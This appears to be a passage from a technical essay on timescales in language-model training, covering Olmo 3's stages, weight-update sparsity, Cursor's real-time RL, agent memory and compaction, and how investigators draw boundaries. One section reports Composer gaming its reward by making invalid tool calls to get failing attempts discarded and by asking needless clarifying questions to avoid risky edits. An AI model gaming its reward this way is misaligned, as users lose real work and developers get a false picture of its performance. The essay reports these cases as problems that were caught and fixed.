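Fine-tuning keeps its weight changes, whereas test-time training usually discards them after one document or problem. Fine-tuning often takes days where pretraining took weeks, so it might seem to be a separate, faster process.

### Six stages of one model

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, settings and checkpoints for every training stage of Olmo 3, a family of language models. In the first three stages, the model learns to predict the next token in general text, then in a selection with more mathematics and code, and then in long documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same kind of training to worked answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour the better of two answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) on the model's own answers.

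The table covers the version with 7 billion weights that reasons step by step before answering.

| Stage | Data | Updates | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 1.41 million | 0.0003 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 47,700 | 0.00021 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 11,900 | 0.00021 |
| SFT | 45.4 billion tokens | about 45,000 | 0.00005 |
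| DPO | 150,000 pairs of answers | 1,170 | 0.00000008 |
| RL | about 717,000 answers | 1,400 | 0.000001 |

The numbers of updates before the RL stage are calculated from the amount of data and the batch size. For SFT, this assumes that the 45.4 billion tokens include both passes through the data.

Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, but the weights settle more slowly because the learning rate is lower. At learning rate η, a direction with curvature a settles in about 1/(ηa) steps. A direction that settled in 1,000 steps at the peak learning rate of pretraining would therefore need 300,000 at the RL stage's learning rate if its curvature stayed the same. The RL stage ends after 1,400 steps. Updates can also be less frequent. For the version with 32 billion weights, pretraining made an update about every 6 seconds, while RL took up to 10 minutes for each one, partly because the model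 first has to write the answers.

The stages also run one after another, and each changes the same weights. Pretraining has stopped by the time RL starts, so there aren't two concurrent speeds to compare.

### Do later stages change a separate group of weights?

A later stage could still reveal a boundary inside the network if it changed one group of weights and left the rest alone. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, seemed to find such a group. They compared released models before and after training and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL, broadly defined to include DPO, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and the resulting models did as well as the originals or better. In two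 runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Much of this pattern comes from how the weights are stored. The models were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that a weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its bfloat16 value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, or 26 typical steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000003. In the paper's RL runs, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. The optimizer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until they cross the threshold.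 The paper also cites earlier work in which weights no longer stayed unchanged when the whole run used 32-bit numbers.

The share of changed weights also depends on the length of the run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that it grows as RL continues. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that about 98% of the weights had changed in every fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B it examined, including the one trained with RL.

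*What Broke & Why* (2026) rejects the idea of a subnetwork because no weight in its runs moved by more than 1% of the weights' standard deviation. But these small changes could still be concentrated in one group of weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that RL tends to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, and that rounding only makes this tendency easier to see. This tendency is a matter of degree, so it does not imply a gap between weights that move and weights that don't.

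It is as unclear whether fine-tuning changes only a few special directions as whether it changes only a few special weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changes have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, which means they use almost every independent direction available. But rank counts each direction equally, however little it contributes. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues in which a rank-one approximation of an RL change, which keeps only one direction per matrix, preserved most of the improvement.

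### Small changes with large effects

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far each training stage of Olmo 3 moved the weights, as a fraction of their overall size. Two long stretches of pretraining moved them by 37% to 38% and SFT by 15% to 16%, but RL and DPO moved them by only about 0.01% to 0.15%. Much of this difference comes from the low learning rates in RL and DPO. The learning rate sets the size of Adam's steps, so 1,400 steps at a rate of 0.000001 can move a weight by about 0.0014 at most.

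Such small changes can still alter behaviour sharply. Shiromani compared the change from each training stage with random changes of the same size, measuring how much each altered the model's next-token probabilities. The ratio, called leverage, was about 1 for pretraining, 5.5 for SFT, and between 388 and 1,508 for RL. Because the effect of a small change grows with the square of its size, a random change would have to be about 26 times as large to have the same effect as a change with a leverage of 700.

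Part of this difference comes from how far each stage moves the weights. In controlled runs, SFT and DPO lost leverage as the weights moved further, so a stage that stops early tends to show higher leverage. When both had moved the weights by about 0.1%, DPO's leverage was only two to four times that of SFT. Even so, the distance the weights move is a poor guide to how quickly behaviour changes, and the amount of data can be misleading too. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, fine-tuning on just eight questions made a model sometimes ignore what was in its prompt.

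### A new checkpoint every five hours

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traditional assumption in continual learning research that a model acquires its abilities in a dedicated stage before release. People then use the same weights until a new version replaces them, usually weeks or months later. Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, came from another 21 days of RL after the first release.

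*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that keeps training a model while people use it. The model, Composer, edits programs and runs commands in a code editor made by their company, Cursor. In each cycle, the system collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the new version. Cursor releases the new version if its performance has not dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours, a hundredth of the time that Olmo's extra training took.

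Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by A/B testing them on different users. With the updated version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays were 10.3% shorter. These gains are modest, and their reliability is hard to judge without the number of users or a margin of error.

Users respond to an edit within an hour, so feedback arrives only about five times as fast as the weights change. This gap could close, because Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Cursor may have replaced the checkpoint that started a task by the time the agent returns. Condition 2 would also become harder to meet, because much of the feedback on a checkpoint would arrive after its successor was in use.

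The gap looks far wider when counted in tokens, because billions of tokens from many simultaneous users pass between updates. Adding users would widen it further without slowing the rate at which any weight changes, just as adding blocks to GPT-2's batch of 480 would.

A five-hour cycle is the time between updates. The relaxation time, which is how long the weights take to settle after a change in what users want, could be one cycle or fifty. Cursor could estimate it by correcting a faulty reward and measuring how long the affected behaviour takes to recover.

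### When behaviour shapes the training data

The text used in pretraining doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but in Cursor's system that behaviour helps determine the data the model trains on next. The fast part (the model's behaviour) therefore influences the slow part (its weights) more directly. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which this feedback moved the weights in an unwanted direction.

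The first involved tool calls, which Composer often needs to read files or run commands. The system originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a negative reward. If success has a reward of 1 and failure −1, for example, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success gives an average reward of −0.4, while a discarded attempt gives a reward of 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

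In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many. Cursor noticed the decline in edits and changed the reward. Otherwise, the model would have ended up making far fewer edits.

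For condition 3, an obvious summary of the fast part is the average reward, which would not have predicted either change. Two checkpoints could have the same average reward, one by solving tasks and the other by avoiding penalties, and training would push their weights in different directions. To predict the direction, an investigator would also have needed the rate of broken tool calls in one case and the rate of clarifying questions in the other. As in pretraining, the full gradient and the optimizer state would still be enough, but they hardly summarize the fast part.

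These cases also make condition 4 harder to meet. The rate of broken calls probably did little to predict the next update until the weights had changed enough for the model to exploit those calls. A summary that works for one checkpoint can therefore fail for a later one, even though the division between activations and weights stays the same.

### New weights or new instructions?

A developer can also update a model's instructions without changing its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of keeping the language model Qwen3-8B up to date. Two, GEPA and ACE, rewrite instructions or notes in the prompt. Four train all the weights: ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), two methods that keep the model close to its earlier version (SDFT and SDPO), and a form of reinforcement learning (GRPO). The other two compress context into small additions or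 temporary weight changes.

In the first test, the model learned three unrelated tasks one after another, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when the next task, biology, began. SDFT was the only method that finished all three tasks at or above the original model's level.

The second test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 for how well they matched the correct ones. GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring up to 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which had kept the earlier tasks well, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts. GRPO scored on average 0.016 higher than the original model on changed facts. Of the methods that trained all the weights, it was the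 only one whose scores on changed and unchanged facts did not move in opposite directions.

GRPO did worse in a third test, where the reward was unreliable. The model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO lost accuracy on both past and future years, while SDFT improved on future ones.

Notes written by ACE and SFT both helped models carry out sequences of actions in an email program. The notes raised a larger model's success on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model went from zero to 40% after SFT on a stronger model's successful attempts.

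These results do not support a simple division between short-lived knowledge in instructions and lasting knowledge in weights. GEPA's instructions lost a skill within one stage, and SDFT's weights also lost facts that should have stayed the same. In both places, learning new facts disturbed unrelated ones, as it had when Song and colleagues wrote access codes into a model's weights. The study used one fairly small model for most of its tests. Because the researchers decided when each stage ended, the losses show what later training overwrites but cannot be used to estimate a relaxation time in days or months.

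### Can testing keep up with the updates?

Losing certification may be a greater burden than computing time when updating a model in service, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning*. After its release, a model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews, tests with other software and sometimes approval from an outside body. All of this evidence applies to one exact file. Fine-tuning produces a different file, so people have to gather the evidence again.

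Shiromani's measurements suggest that moving the weights by a thousandth can sharply alter behaviour, so a developer cannot assume that old test results still apply after a small update. Cursor tests every checkpoint for significant regressions before releasing it, but it discovered the falling rate of edits through monitoring.

Frequent updates also leave little time for testing. For the larger Olmo 3 model, evaluating, merging and confirming the SFT checkpoints took about 12 hours, more than twice as long as Cursor's full update cycle. Cursor could release as many as 67 newer checkpoints during a two-week outside review. If releases were months apart, people would still be using the reviewed model when the review ended. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and each would need its own tests.

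Liu, Lu and colleagues propose a way to update a model without changing the certified file. Many released models store each weight as a 4-bit code for one of 16 values, so a range of numbers rounds to each code. If neighbouring values are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, for example, any number between 0.11 and 0.13 rounds to 0.12. Their method lets each weight move only within its range and keeps the changes in a separate file. Rounding the updated weights gives back the released codes exactly, and removing the changes restores the original model.

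They tested the method on a model with 8 billion weights, which learned six sets of facts in sequence while rehearsing earlier ones. It kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each set. But the share of a new set that it learned fell from 76% to 38% in one run and from 82% to 45% in the other. The intervals also filled up, so after every second set the researchers had to round the weights again and replace the file with a new one, which changed about a third of the codes.

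Even between these new versions, the updated model computes different outputs, so Liu, Lu and colleagues do not claim that the original tests apply to it. The unchanged file gives testers a fixed reference and a way to undo the update. It also clearly separates the slow codes from the faster changes within the intervals, and anyone can check this separation bit by bit. But the separation is in how the computer stores the weights. The model adds the two parts together before using them, so its behaviour can change while the slow part stays exactly the same.

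## Do long-running agents with memory still have a gap?

An agent's notes can change what it does while its weights stay the same, and they matter most when the agent works for a long time. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that keep making progress over hours, days or weeks and across many context windows. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in one day, according to Stripe, a customer. Anthropic itself reported that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had spent more than a week on largely autonomous genomics research.

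### What an agent keeps, and for how long

A week of work produces far more text than a context window can hold. When the window is nearly full, a procedure called compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, this is done because the conversation has to fit in the window and because a model's answers get worse as a conversation grows. The threshold that triggers compaction is adjustable. In UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for a program that tests AI models, the default is 90% of the window. An example in OpenAI's *Compaction* uses 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic accepts thresholds of 50,000 tokens or more.

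Compaction gives old text something like a relaxation time. Suppose each summary has an 80% chance of keeping a given detail. The chance that the detail survives then falls by a factor of *e* over about 4.5 compactions, or 900,000 tokens with a threshold of 200,000. The 80% is only an illustration, and the real figure is sometimes hard to check. OpenAI, for example, encrypts its summaries and does not intend people to read them.

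An agent can protect a detail from compaction by writing it to a file. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program then loads instructions that people wrote and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to Claude's own notes. Claude opens the notes themselves only when it needs them. The program deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but the notes stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them.

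Like a cached token, a note does not fade. It may have no effect for months and then change what the agent does when a relevant task comes up. It may also stay on disk without ever being useful again, so its time in storage is only an upper limit on how long it matters. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a developer guide to a similar system, recommends deleting files that have gone unread for a long time.

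The weights usually stay fixed during a session, but the developer may replace the model between sessions. All Claude models since Claude 4 can use the memory tool, so a new model can use notes that an older one wrote. Claude Code has a command that searches instruction files for advice written for older models, which suggests that such advice goes out of date. The model can also change within a session. When Fable 5 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request that the safeguards flagged, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

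### How the order of speeds can reverse

A hypothetical agent works on one task for a day and uses a note its owner keeps for three months. It reads and writes about 200,000 tokens an hour and compacts its context when it reaches 200,000 tokens. The table includes two schedules for replacing the checkpoint, one of them Cursor's five-hour cycle.

| What changes | How long each version lasts |
|---|---|
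| Text in the context before compaction | 1 hour |
| Checkpoint, replaced on Cursor's schedule | 5 hours |
| Progress log for the task | 1 day |
| Note | 3 months |
| Checkpoint, replaced twice a year | 6 months |

If the developer releases new weights twice a year, the weights change more slowly than anything else in the table. If the developer instead releases a checkpoint every five hours, the agent would use five or six checkpoints during the day's task. The developer would replace the checkpoint about 432 times while the note stayed the same, so external memory would change more slowly than the weights. The network and the note can be the same in both cases, with only the release schedule differing.

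If the checkpoint changes during a task, the agent can keep its text, but the program normally has to recompute the cached keys and values because the old weights produced them. The text in the context can therefore outlast both the weights and the activations that process it.

However, most of what the weights store survives each update. If the weights took 50 cycles to settle, that would be about ten days, or a ninth of the note's lifetime. They would need more than 432 cycles to be slower than the note. But some of what a model learned in pretraining, such as English grammar, will outlast almost any note. The same weights can therefore hold recent changes that are replaced sooner than external memory and older knowledge that lasts longer.

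### Updating context and weights together

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two places where an agent can store experience. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion weights, 109 tasks in four environments. The model had to repair a Python library (22 tasks), write code that manages files through a set of apps (21), measure temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory (22), and correct queries to a financial database (44). The tasks in each environment were similar enough that experience with one could help with the next. The researchers ran each environment's tasks in five random orders.

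The agent began each task with 16 parallel attempts, and only these counted towards its score. The system then updated the context, the weights or both. After that, the agent made one or two more rounds of attempts at the same task, each with its own update. Because scoring came before any learning from the task, the scores measure what the agent had learned from earlier tasks.

The system updated its context by adding full records of earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. The researchers tried four policies, which differed in whether they accepted failed attempts and whether they dropped the oldest records or stopped adding new ones when the space was full. The system updated its weights by training a LoRA adapter that stayed in place from task to task. One training method, GRPO, makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The other, SDPO, trains the model to imitate a copy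 of itself that has also seen a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one.

The table shows success rates for GRPO and for the context policy with the best average. That policy kept only successful attempts and stopped adding records once the space was full.

| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
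| File apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Financial database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Mean | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context helped more than weight updates overall. Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised the mean by only 2.2 points and made the agent worse at the file tasks. The two means have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the combination is better. But GRPO raised the mean under all four context policies. Under the policy that also kept failed attempts and stopped adding records once full, GRPO added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. SDPO alone lowered the mean to 27.1% and had mixed effects when combined with context.

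The two kinds of update also changed different behaviours. With earlier attempts in its context, the agent spent fewer steps searching code, reading documentation and looking around the laboratory, but it checked its work less. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without first running any exploratory queries. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO, repeated lookups stayed rare and much of the checking came back.

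In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt with context updates alone, it requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted without checking. In an attempt that also used GRPO, it requested the correct $29.75, read the requests back and then submitted. All 16 attempts with both kinds of update succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 with context updates alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues say they have not shown that the extra checking caused the higher success rates.

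The stored context and the weights were both scheduled to update after every round, so update frequency cannot explain why they had different effects. But they matched more in schedule than in how much they actually changed. GRPO took four training steps per round, while a memory policy that stops adding records once the context is full leaves it unchanged from then on. In the Python library environment, the policy that also kept failed attempts filled its space by the fifth task, so the context changed more slowly than the weights over the remaining 17. Over those 17 tasks, success was 43.5% with GRPO and 39.2% without it, though part of the difference may come from earlier weight updates.

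The context and the weights did not work independently. For one task order, Mirtaheri and colleagues removed either the records or the adapter from agents that had learned in both ways, then retested them on tasks they had already seen. In the Python library environment, agents succeeded on 43.8% of attempts with both, 32.1% with only the adapter, and 23.6% with only the records. On the file tasks, an adapter without its records did worse than the original model, even though training without records had improved performance there. The adapter had apparently learned to work only when those records were present.

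### When stored experience helps and when it misleads

A useful note saves the agent from working something out again, but an outdated one can mislead it for as long as the note exists. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests both possibilities in six areas, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. Agents often stuck to early, incorrect conclusions even when feedback contradicted them.

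Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and calculated

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves with experience, so an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, reached 25.4%. When the same model kept notes on a notepad instead, the gain was 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, the gain was 20.1% for the full history, 7.8% for a notepad and 8.6% for notes written by ACE. But Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, reached 20.2%, about the same as the full history. Each task has only tens of problems, and longer tasks might favour notes, because an agent has to shorten its history once the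 context window is full.

The researchers also measured separately how much an agent carried over to the first problem after a change and how much it gained by adapting afterwards. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 carried over the most but adapted less well. ACE carried over almost nothing, although its notes lasted through the change, so a memory can remain in storage after it has stopped being useful.

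Better models may get more from their notes. Anthropic reports that access to stored files improved Fable 5's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 could be writing better notes, using them better, or both.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. The weights stay frozen and the agent's memory carries over from task to task, but the files and app databases it works with start fresh for each task. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores reflect both learning and existing skill, since a capable agent could pass some assignments without remembering anything.

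More memory can also do harm. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites evidence that agents perform worse when their memory grows without restriction, because errors spread through the stored records. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes catastrophic forgetting in agents that rely on memory. Its system forgets less by grouping records of similar work and extracting reusable skills from each group.

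Even correct records can mislead an agent when they are used in a different environment. Mirtaheri and colleagues moved records between four environments and found that records from each of the other three helped the agent repair the Python library, while records from the other environments made it worse at the file tasks.

### On which side of a boundary does memory belong?

Condition 1 requires an empty range of relaxation times. In the imagined agent with a five-hour checkpoint cycle, the widest gap in the table is the factor of 90 between the progress log and the note. A boundary there would put the weights on the fast side with the context. But a real memory contains notes with many lifetimes. Claude Code's notes cover the user's role, corrections, project deadlines and places to find information. A deadline may matter for a week and a person's role for years, so the notes can fill the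 gap. At shorter timescales, a detail with an 80% chance of surviving each summary lasts about 4.5 hours, close to the length of the checkpoint cycle.

Condition 2 is also hard to meet. If the weights are frozen, memory belongs to the fast part and would have to settle. *Agent Memory* (2026) describes memory that agents append to, summarise, link and rewrite as new evidence arrives, so it has no obvious resting point. A size limit can stop the changes, as it did in the Python library environment, but the memory is not then at an equilibrium, because nothing would restore a deleted record. An agent's performance can still level off. In a sales-forecasting task of Asawa and colleagues, the score had risen by the third problem and then held steady, which may be enough for the weaker form of the condition.

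Condition 3 holds trivially if the developer never trains on the agent's work, because the notes then have no effect on the weights. If the developer does train on it, a short summary of the memory is unlikely to predict the next change in the weights. GRPO added 6.3 points under one context policy and 1.1 under another that accepted the same kinds of record but dropped the oldest when full. A summary that gave only the number of records and their success rate would leave out much of what matters, such as whether an old table name is still in use. *REM* (2026) adds that the value of a recalled experience depends on the state of the agent that receives it, so an investigator would have to know both the experience and the agent's state.

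Condition 4 can hold during a single session with one checkpoint, when the context changes and the weights do not. Over a year, an agent's notes may change faster or slower than its weights, depending on the release schedule. *Continual Learning Exam* describes learning as a single rule that can update the weights, the stored memory or both, so it does not need to specify which changes faster.

The reversal is also a problem for the proposal to assign slow variables to the base optimizer and fast ones to the learner inside the network. On Cursor's schedule, anyone following it would attribute a three-month-old note to the base optimizer, even though the agent wrote it while working, and recent weight changes to the learner, even though training made them.

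## Would two investigators draw the same boundaries?

A developer who changes an agent's release schedule changes the system itself, and this can reverse the order of speeds in the agent. A boundary can also move when only the description changes. Two investigators with the same training log may divide the network differently, without either making a mistake, because they count time in different units, watch for different periods or measure curvature in different coordinates.

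### Units and windows

Changing the unit of time doesn't change the separation ratio if one conversion factor applies to everything. If every update uses 491,520 tokens, relaxation times of 10 and 1,000 updates become about 4.9 million and 492 million tokens, and the ratio is 100 either way. But when parts of a system run in parallel, the ratio can depend on the unit. In the GPT-2 run, the interval between updates measured in tokens is 480 times the length of a block, but measured in seconds the ratio would be close to 1 if enough processors ran all 480 blocks at once.

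The conversion factor can also differ between runs. Meterez and colleagues took a quadratic approximation of the loss 60% of the way through training and measured how long it stayed accurate. It lasted for 0.3% of the run's tokens (about 137 updates) with batches of 64 sequences, and for 2.6% (about 74 updates) with batches of 1,024. With the larger batches, the approximation lasted about nine times as long in tokens but only about half as long in updates.

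How long investigators watch a network affects where they draw the boundary, even when they use the same units. Suppose a network has eight quantities with relaxation times of 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 updates. An investigator who watches for 100 updates sees the first two settle and the last four barely move. One who watches for 1,000 updates sees the first four settle and only the last two barely move. Both find a fast group and a slow group, but their dividing lines are a factor of ten apart.

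If the only relaxation times were 10, 30, 10,000 and 30,000, both investigators would draw the boundary between 30 and 10,000. Investigators with different windows can agree when there is a wide gap, but in a continuum the boundary depends on the window.

### Coordinates and optimizers

A network can compute exactly the same function with different weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) studied networks of rectified units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights entering a layer of such units by a positive number α, and dividing the weights leaving it by α, changes the Hessian but not the output.

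For example, suppose a network has two separate paths, and each one multiplies a positive input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. If the network should return each input unchanged, a simple loss is

L = ½(a₁b₁ − 1)² + ½(a₂b₂ − 1)².

At a minimum of the loss, the two nonzero eigenvalues are a₁² + b₁² and a₂² + b₂². If every weight is 1, both are 2, and at a learning rate of 0.001 an error on either path takes about 500 updates to settle. If a₁ is instead 10 and b₁ is 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the first eigenvalue is about 100, so an error on the first path settles in about 10 updates. The separation ratio rises from 1 to 50.

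This new gap is real, because gradient descent would correct one path 50 times faster than the other. But it depends on the weights and the training rule, so an investigator who knows only the function the network computes could not find it. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling a network with one hidden layer of these units can make any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily sharp.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) deals with relabelling the weights a network already has, which is different from moving to new weights. If a weight is recorded in units a tenth as large, its number becomes ten times as large and a curvature of 2 becomes 0.02. The training rule has to change units too, which makes its steps 100 times as large relative to the gradient, so the relaxation time stays the same.

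Kristiadi and colleagues express this with a metric G, a matrix that defines distances between settings of the weights. At a minimum of the loss, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian, are the same in all coordinates if G is converted along with H. This holds for any valid metric, so it does not determine which one to use. For relaxation times, a natural choice is the optimizer's scaling matrix P. If each update subtracts ηP⁻¹ times the gradient, the relaxation times depend on the eigenvalues of P⁻¹H.

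Some changes of coordinates, such as those described in *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), multiply every eigenvalue by the same factor. This leaves the ratios between eigenvalues, and therefore the gap, unchanged. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes a curvature measure based on how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in its weights. This measure is exactly independent of coordinates in theory. Its practical estimate still shifted when the researchers rescaled the layers, but far less than ordinary sharpness did.

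Adam's scaling can remove a gap or leave it intact. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, explains why with two matrices that have the same eigenvalues, for example 100 and 1.

| | Hessian | Ratio before scaling | Ratio after dividing by the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep direction along one weight | 100, 0 / 0, 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Steep direction an equal mix of both weights | 50.5, 49.5 / 49.5, 50.5 | 100 | 100 |

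In the first case, giving each weight its own step size makes both directions equally fast. In the second, both weights have the same curvature, so separate step sizes don't help. Adam scales each weight's step according to the typical size of its gradient, which may differ from the diagonal of the Hessian. In a group of networks trained to reproduce images, Podorozhny found that Adam's scaling reduced the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue by a factor of 16 to 887.

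The choice of Hessian can even change the history an investigator reports. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with Adam, using all the training data at every step. The preconditioned Hessian's sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there, while the ordinary Hessian's sharpness usually kept rising. An investigator using the preconditioned Hessian would report that the fastest direction had reached a steady speed, while one using the ordinary Hessian would usually report that it was still speeding up. When Cohen and colleagues trained the same kind of network from scratch with Adam's scaling fixed at values saved from the middle of one run, the ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising too.

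The investigators could settle this disagreement by agreeing to measure speeds in the actual training run. The preconditioned Hessian is the better guide to those speeds. *Taming Curvature* (2026) also notes that the criterion for stable training depends on the optimizer.

### Thresholds and stages

Investigators with the same list of relaxation times can still disagree about what counts as a gap. For example, if the times are 1, 3, 30, 90 and 1,800 updates, neighbouring times differ by factors of 3, 10, 3 and 20. A minimum ratio of 2 gives four boundaries, 5 gives two, 15 gives one and 25 gives none.

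Podorozhny points out a further problem with a fixed cutoff on the eigenvalues. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every eigenvalue by the same constant, so the cutoff would reclassify directions even though the shape of the landscape had not changed. He therefore defines "stiff" directions as those with eigenvalues above 10% of the largest, and "flat" directions as those with eigenvalues whose absolute value is at most 0.1% of the largest. The directions in between have no label, but they contained nearly all of the gradient's squared length in all his benchmarks.

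Two investigators could draw different boundaries if they measure curvature at different stages of training, because curvature describes only the neighbourhood of one checkpoint. The quadratic approximation of Meterez and colleagues breaks down much faster early in training than late, so a boundary calculated from early curvature may be out of date almost immediately. In the two-layer model of Imai and colleagues, the separation ratio rose from about 6 to about 260 within one run, so an investigator who required a ratio of at least 50 would find no boundary at the start and a clear one later.

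### Does relative mean unreal?

Weinberger argues that this dependence on timescale extends to cause and effect. In an example from Simon and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a wheat harvest depends on rainfall and the area planted. Over a few years, rainfall is an external cause because it affects the harvest but the harvest barely affects it. Over a century, farming changes the climate, so rainfall is no longer external.

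A cause can affect something in the short run but not in the long run. In a bathtub with the tap running, a larger drain at first lets water out faster. The depth then falls, which lowers the pressure at the drain until the outflow again equals the inflow. In the long run, the size of the drain affects the depth but not the outflow, which depends only on how fast water comes in.

Two operations connect descriptions of a system at different timescales. Equilibration moves to a longer timescale by treating a variable as already settled. Exogenization moves to a shorter one by treating very slow variables as constant and very weak influences as absent. In Cursor's system, a checkpoint is an external cause of the model's behaviour over an hour. Over a week, that behaviour generates training data that helps determine the next checkpoints, so the weights are no longer external.

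Weinberger argues that even a complete description would depend on timescale, because causal models assume that some variables are external and some are independent, and which ones qualify depends on the timescale. His argument makes levels relative to a timescale, but not unreal. Once someone has chosen a period of five years, the effect of wheat on rainfall over that period has a definite size, and anyone can measure whether it is small enough to ignore. Ignoring it makes the simplified model slightly false, but that error can be measured too.

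Lampinen and colleagues took a similar position on kinds of learning in December 2024, describing their own boundaries between observations, sequences and contexts as somewhat arbitrary. The way a program splits text into tokens can determine whether a task involves in-context learning. For instance, a model needs context to predict "York" after "New" if they are two tokens, but not if "New York" is one token. Test-time training blurs the distinction between learning within a context and learning across contexts, as does the common practice of packing several documents into one training sequence and letting the model attend across them.

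They suggest that the model could instead be seen as a single system adapting continually to a stream of data, with no sharp division between the present context and the past. But they add that the boundaries have real effects once engineers build different mechanisms on either side. For example, transformers generalise differently from what they learn in context than from what they learn in their weights. Two investigators could therefore agree on a boundary by testing how each mechanism generalises, even if they found no clear gap in speed.

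### Scoring a group at a chosen timescale

Simon and Ando's theorem requires every state to belong to exactly one block, and all blocks to settle before any of them exchange much. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, drop both requirements. They score one group of states at a time, without needing to know the rest of the system. The score, called severability, is

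severability = ½(retention + mixing).

Retention and mixing both depend on a chosen time t and lie between 0 and 1. Retention is the probability that a random walker that starts in the group has not left by time t. Mixing measures how little the positions of the remaining walkers depend on where they started. In a good group, walkers stay long enough to mix.

The four-state system with two pairs shows how the score works. For a crossing probability of 0.01, the severability of pair A is

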